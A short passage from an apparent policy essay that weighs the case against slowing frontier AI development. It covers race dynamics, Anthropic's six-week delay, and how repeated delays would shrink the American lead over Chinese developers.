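Anyone who opposes slowing down on these grounds needs three things to be true. Rivals must keep going when the leaders slow down, the delay must be long enough to change who is ahead, and falling behind must be worse than the accidents that a slower pace would prevent. The last is the hardest to establish after July, because a laboratory can now seriously damage its own country's companies even if no rival overtakes it.

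On the second, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Anthropic could therefore lose its place among American companies, but the delay would use up only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The delay also holds back more work than it would have a year ago, because Anthropic is now improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast, by METR's estimate.

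Repeated delays would reduce the American lead more. If American laboratories lost six weeks on every new model and Chinese developers never slowed down, a six-month lead would last through four delays and a 12-month lead through eight. But if Chinese developers depend on American models as much as Second Thoughts argues, they would also slow down somewhat, and the lead would last longer.
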